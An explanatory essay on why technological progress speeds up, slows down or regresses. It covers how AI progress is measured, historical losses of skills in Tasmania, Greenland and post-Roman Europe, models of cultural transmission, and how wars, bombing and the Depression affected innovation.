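# Why technological progress speeds up and slows down, and what sets the pace of AI

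## What does it mean for technology to advance faster or slower?

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to do. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defines technology as all the useful know-how that people can pass on to one another, which includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors and sorting algorithms. Historians, economists and, more recently, forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) study how quickly this know-how grows and why it grows so much faster at some times than at others.

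For most of history, technology advanced too slowly for anyone to notice. Bostrom writes that only a comparison across great spans of time would have shown the change, and nobody had the archaeology or the records to make one. His population figures give a rough idea of how the pace has changed since, because better technology is a large part of why there are more people. About 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago. The population reached 200 million by the year 1, one billion in 1835 and 6.6 billion when he was writing. It doubled about every 1,500 years in the first period, every 800 years in the second and every 60 years in the third.

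### Level and rate

Those figures mix two quantities, the level of technology and its rate of progress. The level is what people can do at a given time, and the rate is how fast the level rises. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That finding is about the rate, and would be compatible with almost any level. A field's level keeps rising even if its rate drops by half.

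Someone who says that technology only moves forward could mean any of these:

1. The level never falls.
2. The level keeps rising.
3. The level rises at a steady rate.

The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, but the reverse implications do not hold. Suppose a society's level in successive centuries is 10, 10, 10, 12, 30 and 31. The level never falls, so the first claim is true, even though the level stays flat for two centuries, rises slightly, more than doubles in the next century and then barely rises. Bostrom thinks history shows an unmistakable upward pattern, but he allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time, or never, with a slow trickle of invention instead.

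It also matters whether we mean a region's level of technology or the world's. Bostrom grants that some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods, but he holds that every past collapse was local and that other advanced societies carried on. So the first claim can be false for a region that lost a technology and still be true for the world.

The pace of progress also depends on whether we measure the frontier, which is the best that anyone can do, or diffusion, which is the spread of existing technology to its users. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. *Technological progress* (2021), a blog essay, gives nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. Both work, but the essay argues that regulation and opposition have kept much of the world from benefiting. In those places, progress looks stagnant if measured by the number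 of users, but not if measured by what is technically possible.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If the doubling time is *d*, the level after a time *t* is the starting level times 2^(*t*/*d*). Bostrom uses the world economy as an example. If it kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. The second sevenfold rise would add seven times as much wealth as the first, even though the growth rate stayed the same.

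"Rate" is ambiguous. During exponential growth, the amount added each year rises, while the proportional rate, the percentage added each year, stays constant. Forecasters usually mean the proportional rate, and they use "acceleration" to mean that the doubling time has become shorter. Halving the doubling time squares the factor by which a quantity grows each year. A doubling every 7 months, METR's older estimate for one measure of AI, comes to about 3.3 times a year. A doubling every 3.5 months comes to more than 10 times a year, roughly the pace that the post *METR Time Horizons* reports for recent models.

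Single technologies seldom grow exponentially indefinitely. More often they follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near some limit. Adoption tends to follow the same pattern, because a product eventually runs out of people who don't already own it. S-curves are hard to forecast because the early part looks just like an exponential. For example, suppose two technologies both start at 1 and roughly double each year at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. If both follow the standard S-curve, the logistic, they reach 7.5 and 7.9 after three years, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten years they reach 91 and 506. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its own data on AI, because small differences in data from only the early part of the curve produce very different estimates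 of the ceiling.

*Technological progress* sketches three views of what many S-curves add up to. The first, associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is that every invention makes the next one easier, so progress as a whole is exponential. Of the three, only this view comes close to implying a steady rate. The second is that people make the easiest inventions first, so progress gets harder. The third is that the pace is mostly random. Sometimes many inventions are within reach and their steep phases coincide, as those of cars, television, passenger aircraft and rocketry did in the mid-twentieth century, and sometimes nothing big is within reach for a long time. *Technological progress* leans towards the third view, partly because it does not assume a general pattern that the historical data may not contain.

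### One series, several pictures

Even with perfect data, whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Suppose the longest job a machine can do takes *x* minutes, and *x* quadruples every year. Two tests also give the machine a score of *x*/(*x* + *h*), where *h* is the value of *x* that earns 50%. The easy test has *h* = 1 and the hard test has *h* = 256. Neither score can go above 100%.

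| Year | Level (minutes) | Gain on the year before | Doublings since year 1 | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 80% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 94% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 6 | 98.5% | 20% |
| 5 | 256 | 192 | 8 | 99.6% | 50% |

On a linear axis, where each step up the page adds the same number of minutes, the curve rises steeply, and the gain in the last year is three times the whole level reached before it. On a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies by the same factor, the same numbers form a straight line because they double twice a year. Scores on the easy test rise by 30 points, then 14, then 4, then 1, so anyone plotting them would report that progress had stalled. Scores on the hard test rise by nearly the same amounts in reverse order, so progress would appear to be speeding up.

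However, every column rises at every step, and all of them would have fallen if the machine had got worse one year. So the first two claims, that the level never falls and that it keeps rising, don't depend on which scale we use, as long as it keeps the order right. The third claim does depend on the scale, so "steady" and "accelerating" mean little until someone names one. Many arguments about whether AI is slowing down are between people looking at different columns.

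The usual remedy is to stay on one scale and look for a trend break, meaning a lasting change in slope rather than noise around an unchanged slope. This helps if one unit means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Minutes and dollars are at least fixed units, but anyone using test scores has to assume that a point means the same thing across the scale.

### How people measure the advance of AI

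Some AI measures track what goes into a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of performance requires, so if new methods reach the same result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, so four times the compute at three times the efficiency is twelve times the effective compute. On the old trend of a hundredfold increase in training compute per generation, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its main training stage, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for the previous model, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

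Other measures track outputs. Developers of language models begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and its successor GPT-4 at about 0.91, measured on OpenAI's own code. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss cannot reach zero, because no one can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near that limit, while each small drop in loss brings a larger gain in ability, the reverse of the easy test in the table.

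Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, such as those from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

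The ceiling problem is clearest in benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single score for each model, with more credit for success on harder tests. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI treats a change in the slope of scores over time as a sign of faster or slower progress. This assumes that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which Epoch AI says should hold "in theory".

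The time horizon, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, so a two-hour horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, and the AI may finish them much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

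When Epoch AI launched its index, about five points on it corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on the index is therefore an exponential in the time horizon, as with the two ways of drawing the imaginary machine. The choice of measure can even affect whether there seems to have been a trend break. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four metrics, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

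### "Absent a global disaster"

People who expect technology to keep advancing usually add a proviso about disasters. Its best-known philosophical form is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. As long as scientific and technological efforts do not "effectively cease", he proposes, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. (The wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important basic" and extends the idea to every capability that physics allows, which is a good deal bolder.)

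Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. He argues against the second possibility on the grounds that neglect rarely lasts, because either researchers find an indirect route to the same capability or general advances make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This argument is persuasive over thousands of years but offers little help in predicting the next twenty.

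The conjecture is about the level technology eventually reaches, not when it gets there. It would still hold after long standstills and even losses, as long as people later recovered what was lost. It depends on research not ending, which is different from there being no disaster. Research could continue somewhere after a terrible war, and it could in principle end without any catastrophe if people simply stopped doing it.

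The other well-known version concerns the rate, and AI in particular. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon considered how soon AI might match human intelligence and listed what could change the date. Their "speed bumps" are:

- an end to Moore's law, the decades-long trend of exponential growth in the power of computer chips;
- the depletion of low-hanging fruit, so that each new discovery takes more effort than the last;
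- societal collapse, whether its cause is political, economic, technological or natural;
- disinclination, meaning that people choose not to build such AI or actively prevent it.

Their "accelerators" are:

- more hardware;
- better algorithms;
- massive datasets;
- progress in psychology and neuroscience, which could show how brains do what they do;
- accelerated science, as the world's research effort grows and its tools improve;
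- economic incentive;
- first-mover incentives, the advantage that a state or company expects from getting there first.

Disaster, the only condition in the popular proviso, is one of four speed bumps and takes up one line out of eleven. The other three could slow AI down even if the world were at peace and every laboratory stayed open.

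## Has technology ever gone backwards?

Technology has gone backwards many times, though nearly always in one region while people elsewhere kept the knowledge. The usual term for this is technological regress, meaning that a society loses the ability to do something it could do before. Regress is hard to prove for the distant past, because when a tool disappears from the archaeological record, people may have forgotten how to make it or may no longer have wanted it.

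### Tasmania and the Polar Inuit

The most disputed case is Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) counts only about 24 items in the toolkit Tasmanians had when Europeans arrived. Mainland Australians, 200 km away across the water, had nearly all of those items and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

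Bone tools are better evidence of a loss than the small size of the Tasmanians' toolkit, which might never have been larger. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago. About 3,500 years ago, bone tools disappeared altogether. People had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, which the Tasmanians also lacked when Europeans met them. The Tasmanians instead wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin against the cold.

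Fish bones also disappear about 3,800 years ago, although Henrich reports an estimate that fish had once supplied a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate. He concedes that the fish may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians never fished. However, seal bones continue in the later layers after fish bones disappear. Some technology improved, as stone tools became smaller and finer. *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) notes that Tasmanians began to visit nearby islands about 4,000 years ago, which suggests that they had invented a new kind of canoe-raft.

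The loss is much clearer among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. Their ancestors brought kayaks and dog sledges to the region by about 1400, according to Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*. By the time the explorer John Ross met them in 1818, they believed they were the only people in the universe. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that two later explorers, who spent winters with them in 1853 and 1861, found no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled the local streams. They remembered the missing tools but did not know how to make them.

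In the early 1860s a group of Inuit from Baffin Island reached the Polar Inuit. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had been on the move for some twenty years and had fled north after his second killing, according to *Living in an oasis*. The Polar Inuit adopted the newcomers' tools immediately, and their population stopped shrinking and began to grow. Around 1900 their kayaks still looked like the broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the sleek ones of West Greenland, which is good evidence that the migrants brought the skill of making them.

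The cause of the loss is less certain. Boyd and colleagues blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, knowledgeable people, who were buried with their possessions. But *Life around the North Water ecosystem* puts the end of kayak-building well before the nineteenth century, after a period of isolation and falling population. It also points out that kayaks require wood. Very little driftwood reaches that coast, so the Polar Inuit may first have run short of wood and then, after a generation or two without kayaks, forgotten how to build them.

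Henrich also cites the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose people surely arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century they had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to travel beyond the island group, even though the islanders had plenty of materials.

### Greece after the palaces, Europe after Rome

Large societies have lost skills too. The palaces of Bronze Age Greece kept their accounts in Linear B, a mostly syllabic script. The palaces fell around 1200 BC, and the script disappeared with them. No Greek writing survives from the next four centuries or so, until Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Some of the gap could be an accident of survival, since the Linear B tablets survive only because fires baked the clay. But the new alphabet took nothing from Linear B, which suggests that nobody remembered it. A small number of scribes had used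 the script almost entirely for lists of goods, land and workers, so there was little reason to learn it once the palaces were gone.

The decline after Rome left far more evidence. Aiyar and colleagues collect much of it:

- **Cement.** Roman builders had a mortar that hardened under water. Western Europeans lost the method and recovered it only in the early thirteenth century.
- **Brick.** Building in fired brick stopped north of the Alps in about the fifth century and resumed in the twelfth.
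- **Pottery.** The potter's wheel seems to have gone out of use in some regions, most clearly in Britain.
- **Speed of construction.** The Romans put up the Baths of Caracalla, 228 metres long and 38.5 metres high, in five years. Notre-Dame in Paris took almost ninety.

Greenland's ice gives a rough measure of past metal output, because smelting puts lead into the air and some of it falls with the snow and stays in the layers of ice. Measurements published in 1994 show that lead pollution fell heavily after the western Roman Empire collapsed, and rose again when Europe's population recovered from a low of nearly half its Roman size.

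However, lead in the ice measures how much metal people smelted, and the curve would look the same if they had kept all the Romans' knowledge but had fewer customers. Finds of water-mills, which peak in the second and third centuries, have a similar weakness, because they measure how widely people used a technology, not how advanced the best technology was. Aiyar and colleagues also use a count of major inventions per decade, which falls and then recovers, but a slower rate of invention doesn't necessarily mean that people lost technology they already had. The brick and cement are better evidence of lost knowledge, because people went without these useful materials for centuries and then had to relearn how to make them.

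### How copying errors can destroy a skill

Henrich built a mathematical model to explain how a useful skill could die out even though everyone wanted to keep it. In an example from his later paper, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), an archery master who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices. Most end up scoring about 30, but a few do far better. The best student becomes the next master.

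With the spread of results that Henrich assumes, the best of 1,000 students will score about 180 on average, so the school improves. The best of ten will score about 88 on average. The smaller class may be just as talented and hardworking, but with so few students, it probably won't include anyone who matches the master.

In the general version, each of *N* learners copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. Three quantities matter:

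- α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original.
- β is the spread of the learners' results.
- *N* is the number of learners who can draw on the same pool of experts.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the highest values in repeated samples. If its peak is at *m*, its average is *m* + 0.577β, and the best of *N* people can expect to reach *m* + β(ln *N* + 0.577), where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that person, and its own peak lands α lower. The average moves by the same amount as the peak, so the change in average skill per generation is

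−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

The first term is the loss in copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners to choose the best from. Setting the sum to zero gives ln *N* = α/β − 0.577, so the critical population is

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The skill decays if the population is below that number. The critical population is about 1,700 when α/β is 8, about 600 when it is 7, and about 4,500 when it is 9, because each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the critical population by 2.7. The ratio in the archery example is 6, so that school needs about 230 students to maintain its standard.

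Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, removes children and the elderly, assumes men and women learned different skills, and arrives at about 800 learners. Suppose there had been 4,000 learners before the sea rose. The table shows the change in skill per generation, in units of β.

| | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (α/β = 5) | +3.9 | +2.3 |
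| Harder skill (α/β = 8) | +0.9 | −0.7 |

So simple tools can improve during the same isolation in which harder skills decay, as stone tools did in Tasmania. Isolation also explains why a lost skill might not return, because even if an inventive person rediscovered it, it would decay again over the following generations.

But the model uses only the logarithm of population, so population has a fairly weak effect. In this example, a fivefold drop in learners turns improvement into decline only for skills with a ratio between about 7.3 and 8.9. Easier skills keep improving on the island, and harder ones were already declining before the sea rose. The model could explain a whole list of losses only if many Tasmanian skills fell within that range, and nobody has measured α or β for any of them.

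### The argument over Tasmania

The anthropologist Dwight Read rejects the idea of a harmful loss. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they needed to do. Complicated skills take time to learn, and people may drop them when they change how they get their food.

Henrich replied that a learner can't judge whether throwing a boomerang is worth learning if nobody on the island throws one. He had also compared the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher climate, ten degrees of latitude closer to the pole. They too hunted seals and birds, but with bows, harpoons, nets and sewn bark canoes. It is hard to see why this equipment would have been worth the trouble there but not in Tasmania.

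In the same reply Henrich scored toolkits by adding up the parts in each people's most complex tools across four categories. Climate, measured by effective temperature, explained half the variation between peoples. It predicted a score of 27.4 for Tasmania, which scored 7. The Tiwi, on islands off northern Australia with little outside contact, scored 6 against a predicted 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt, another northern island with the same effective temperature, kept in touch with the mainland and scored close to the prediction. This evidence is suggestive but depends on a handful of islands. The Andaman Islanders, who were also remote, scored above their prediction, and Henrich could only point to hints that they had contact with Asia.

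Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made a more damaging criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). In Henrich's model, the hard skills should be lost first, but they argue that the only artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making, the bone point, is easy to make. You break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined ochre, all of which are harder.

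Critics also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, because in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from their parents, or copy whatever most people do, the link between population size and skill disappears. A group whose skills decline can also keep using a tool by practising more or accepting a smaller catch.

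The critics then looked for studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and found eight. Only two supported the link with complexity. Most of the others favoured environmental risk, the idea that people build more elaborate tools where a failed hunt is more dangerous. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But even this positive result is ambiguous, because larger societies also have more specialists, who could produce the same pattern without Henrich's mechanism.

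Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that most of these tests counted the wrong people. They argued that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, so a small group in constant contact with its neighbours counts as part of a large population. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger, better-connected groups built up more skill.

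They noted that the original paper had already allowed for people copying their parents. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the expression for the change in skill is multiplied by *p*, so skills change more slowly but the critical population stays the same for any *p* above zero. This holds because Henrich assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If people lose as much skill when copying a parent as when copying an expert, the critical population rises, though population size still matters.

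The reply defends the mechanism well. It does much less to defend the Tasmanian evidence, which Henrich and colleagues left for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depended on it. Tasmania remains a plausible example of technological regress, but it is weak evidence for what causes regress.

### How a temporary shock can cause a lasting loss

Aiyar and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which nobody copies badly. Each technique in their model has a fixed cost, such as a workshop or a kiln, so it pays only if there are enough customers. People teach a technique to the next generation only if they are using it. The loss then happens in steps:

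1. A drought or an epidemic reduces the population.
2. With fewer customers, some techniques no longer cover their fixed costs, and people stop using them.
3. Nobody teaches those techniques, so the next generation doesn't know them.
4. The shock passes and the population starts to recover, but it can grow only as far as the remaining techniques allow.
5. People slowly rediscover the lost techniques or invent substitutes, and each one lets the population grow a little more.

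The number of techniques that pay is proportional to the population raised to the power *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is a number below one half that describes how much output rises with the use of each good. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and an epidemic kills half the population. The number of techniques that pay falls by about 18%. If people discover 1% more techniques per generation, recovery takes about 20 generations, or some 500 years, after a shock that may have lasted a single year. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

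Roman brick fits this account well. A large industry made standard bricks in advance and delivered them to building sites, which makes sense only where people build a great deal. When demand collapsed, the industry did too, and nobody had a reason to train brickmakers. The Polar Inuit's loss of the kayak may also fit, though they were short of wood rather than customers. But the model doesn't explain which techniques disappear, because it treats them all alike. It also assumes a closed economy, whereas ideas kept reaching medieval Europe from outside.

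For that reason Aiyar and colleagues thought Easter Island a closer match. They wrote that its population crashed after the islanders destroyed their forest, and that the islanders then forgot how to move their giant statues and build good boats. That history now looks doubtful, because in 2024 Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied ancient genomes from the island and found no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived. The population certainly collapsed later. After slave raids and disease, only 111 islanders remained in 1872, and knowledge of the island's script died out.

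### Did the whole world ever lose a technology?

In almost all of these cases, people elsewhere still had the skill. Mainland Australians went on making bone tools and boomerangs. Other Inuit built kayaks. Egyptians and Babylonians never stopped writing. Builders in Constantinople took less than six years to build Hagia Sophia, a brick church finished in 537, when brick building had ceased north of the Alps. Scholars in the Islamic world preserved Greek medicine that Western Europe had lost. The exceptions are mostly specific items such as the Linear B script, which nobody could read again until 1952.

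Contact between groups matters because it can restore lost technology. After at least four decades without kayaks, the Polar Inuit got them back within a few years of meeting people who could build them. In Henrich's model, trade and travel increase *N* even if the population doesn't grow. Contact may also lead to new inventions. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, migration lets separate populations combine their inventions into new ones.

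Writing also helps, because it preserves a technique while nobody is using it. This prevents the third step in the model of Aiyar and colleagues, who argue that regress was easier before printing and mass literacy, when most know-how existed only in people's heads. But much of what skilled workers know is tacit knowledge, which they haven't put into words and sometimes can't.

The American nuclear weapons programme ran into this problem with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead. A plant in Tennessee made it until the 1980s. When the government later decided to refurbish the warheads, it could no longer make Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the production line, but the new material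 was not right. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The first workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

Fogbank also shows why a large population does not fully protect a skill from being lost. *N* in Henrich's formula is the number of people learning a particular skill, and for many modern skills that number is tiny. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* argues that dividing knowledge among specialists may let a society know more in total while making each part easier to lose. According to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, a population in which many people learn from one teacher can also behave like a much smaller one.

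Modern societies can at least recover lost technologies much faster than earlier ones could. Northern Europe took about seven centuries to start building in brick again. Engineers recovered Fogbank in under a decade, for tens of millions of dollars, because they still had the rest of modern chemistry to work with.

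## What do disasters do to the long-run path of technology?

The fall of Rome cost northern Europe its brickmaking for some seven centuries. Modern wars and depressions have done nothing comparable, and some economists think that a few of them even sped technology up. A disaster could change the long-run path in three ways:

- a lasting drop, in which the level falls and never gets back to where the old trend would have taken it;
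- a delay, in which the level falls behind and later rejoins the old trend;
- a faster path, in which the level eventually overtakes the old trend and keeps pulling away.

Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year and a war puts it ten years behind its old trend. If growth then resumes at 2%, the technology will soon pass its pre-war peak but stay 18% below the old trend permanently. If it grows at 3% until it catches up, it rejoins the trend after about 20 years. If growth settles permanently at 2.5%, it overtakes the trend after about 40 years. These paths are hard to tell apart in the first decade, so a quick rebound is weak evidence that the technology will return to its old trend.

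### Bombed cities and lost scientists

The best-known evidence for a return to trend comes from Japan. American bombers devastated 66 cities there in the Second World War, mostly in the last five months. They destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities and two-thirds of the productive capacity, killed 300,000 people and left 40% of the residents homeless. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. The bombing did little damage to about 80% of them, so these could be compared with the rest.

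Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the population and asked how much of its wartime loss it later made up. Leaving out the other factors they allowed for, their equation is

growth after the war = *c* × growth during the war.

A *c* of 0 would mean the losses were permanent, and a *c* of −1 would mean cities regained everything they had lost. Wartime growth also reflected things other than bombing, so the two economists used only the part that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. For 1947 to 1960 they found a *c* of −1.05. After they accounted for each city's prewar growth rate, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The bombing's effect on the relative size of cities had disappeared in less than 20 years.

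Returning refugees may explain part of the recovery, but they can't explain all of it in Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about 21% of the population, or in Nagasaki, where it killed 8.5%. Both cities returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most. Government rebuilding money accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960.

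Bombed cities also typically regained their share of the country's manufacturing, according to *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), a study by the same economists of eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* found that Hiroshima's flattened centre was the city's main business district again within five years, and that none of the site's measured advantages explains why.

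However, this research is about where people live and work, which is only indirect evidence about technology. It also uses each city's share of the national total, so a setback that hit every Japanese city equally would not appear in it. The bombs destroyed buildings and machines but left most of the country's engineers alive.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, separated the effect of losing scientists from the effect of losing facilities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs later wrecked university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread between departments), and output stayed lower. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. This is the best modern evidence for a lasting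 drop, at least in one country. The world lost less than Germany did, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working in Britain and the United States.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital* that ordinary laboratory equipment is easy to replace because anyone can buy it. Waldinger's result may therefore not apply to highly specialised equipment, such as that used in chip factories.

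This evidence suggests that plagues, which kill people but leave buildings standing, should do more lasting harm than bombs. The Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europeans, is weak evidence that a disaster can speed up technological progress. The historian David Herlihy argued that it did, because the shortage of workers encouraged labour-saving inventions, including the printing press. English labourers did earn far more a century after the plague than before it, but their real wages fell again as the population recovered, which suggests that they had been better off mainly because there was more land per person.

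### Did the Second World War speed up American technology?

Before the Second World War, the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, its new Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The work led to advances in radar, rockets, early computing and the mass production of penicillin. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

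Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, divided American patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and compared clusters that had received a lot of this money with clusters that had received none. Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly, and by 1960 were at ten times their pre-war number.

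The growth came from firms other than the wartime contractors. Established local firms patented more, new firms started up, and others moved in from elsewhere, so the clusters kept growing without depending on further government money.

A county could do well just by attracting inventors from other counties, so Gross and Sampat also compared countries. Patenting in the most heavily funded fields rose over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France, after allowing for general differences between the countries and between fields. The gain therefore can't have come only from inventors moving between American counties, but some of it may have come at the expense of other countries or other kinds of research.

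This is good evidence that the programme put electronics and communications on a faster path. But the gains came from money and organisation, which a government could also provide in peacetime, and not from the bombing, which happened elsewhere. Gross and Sampat also say it is hard to know whether a similar programme would have such large effects today, when research is bigger and more global.

Alexander Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that American manufacturing was less productive after the Second World War than before it, contrary to the popular view that industry learned so much from building ships and bombers that it became permanently more productive. He measures total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital and the usual proxy for technology across an economy. In manufacturing, it fell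 by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, then partly recovered, so the fall from 1941 to 1948 averaged 1.4% a year. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), Field compares this with a rise of 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. If that earlier pace had continued, productivity in 1948 would have been about 24% above its 1941 level instead of about 9% below it.

Field blames the sudden change in what factories made. Workers got better at building each product, but the product kept changing. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. Each B-24 costs less than the one before, but when production switches to the more advanced B-29, costs jump before they start to fall again. Productivity seems to be rising at almost every moment, yet it may be no higher at the end than at the start. Most of what people learned was specific to weapons that the country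 stopped making in 1945.

Field's estimate for 1941 to 1948 is uncertain because it relies on a large increase in capital, 6.75% a year, much of it in plants that the government built for the war. Capital has a weight of 0.3 in his calculation. If half of that growth was useless to peacetime factories, leaving it out would reduce the estimated fall in productivity to about 0.4% a year. Field thinks he more likely underestimated the fall, because the newer machinery did more work than its value suggests. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's overall argument. Still, on either calculation, manufacturing productivity did far worse than in the 1930s.

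The two findings are compatible because Gross and Sampat count inventions, up to 1970, in the areas of technology that received wartime money, while Field measures how efficiently factories as a whole were running in 1948. The war seems to have sped up a few technologies and delayed the rest. Growth in industrial research employment slowed during the war, and federal spending on research outside defence fell substantially.

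### Was the Depression good for innovation?

Field (2003) argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. He thinks this progress laid the foundations of post-war prosperity before the United States entered the war.

Field's choice of end date determines whether productivity appears to have grown faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, when it grew 1.97% a year. Productivity tends to look weak in a slump and jump in a recovery, so he compares years when the economy was near a peak. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had stopped at 1937, when 14.3% of workers were still unemployed, and found productivity growth of 1.6% a year. Field continued to 1941, when unemployment was 9.9% and most war production had yet to begin, and found 2.27%.

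American manufacturers also increased their research staff from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940, even though unemployment stayed high. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field also credits new roads, bridges and dams, and the last stage of factories' switch to electric motors.

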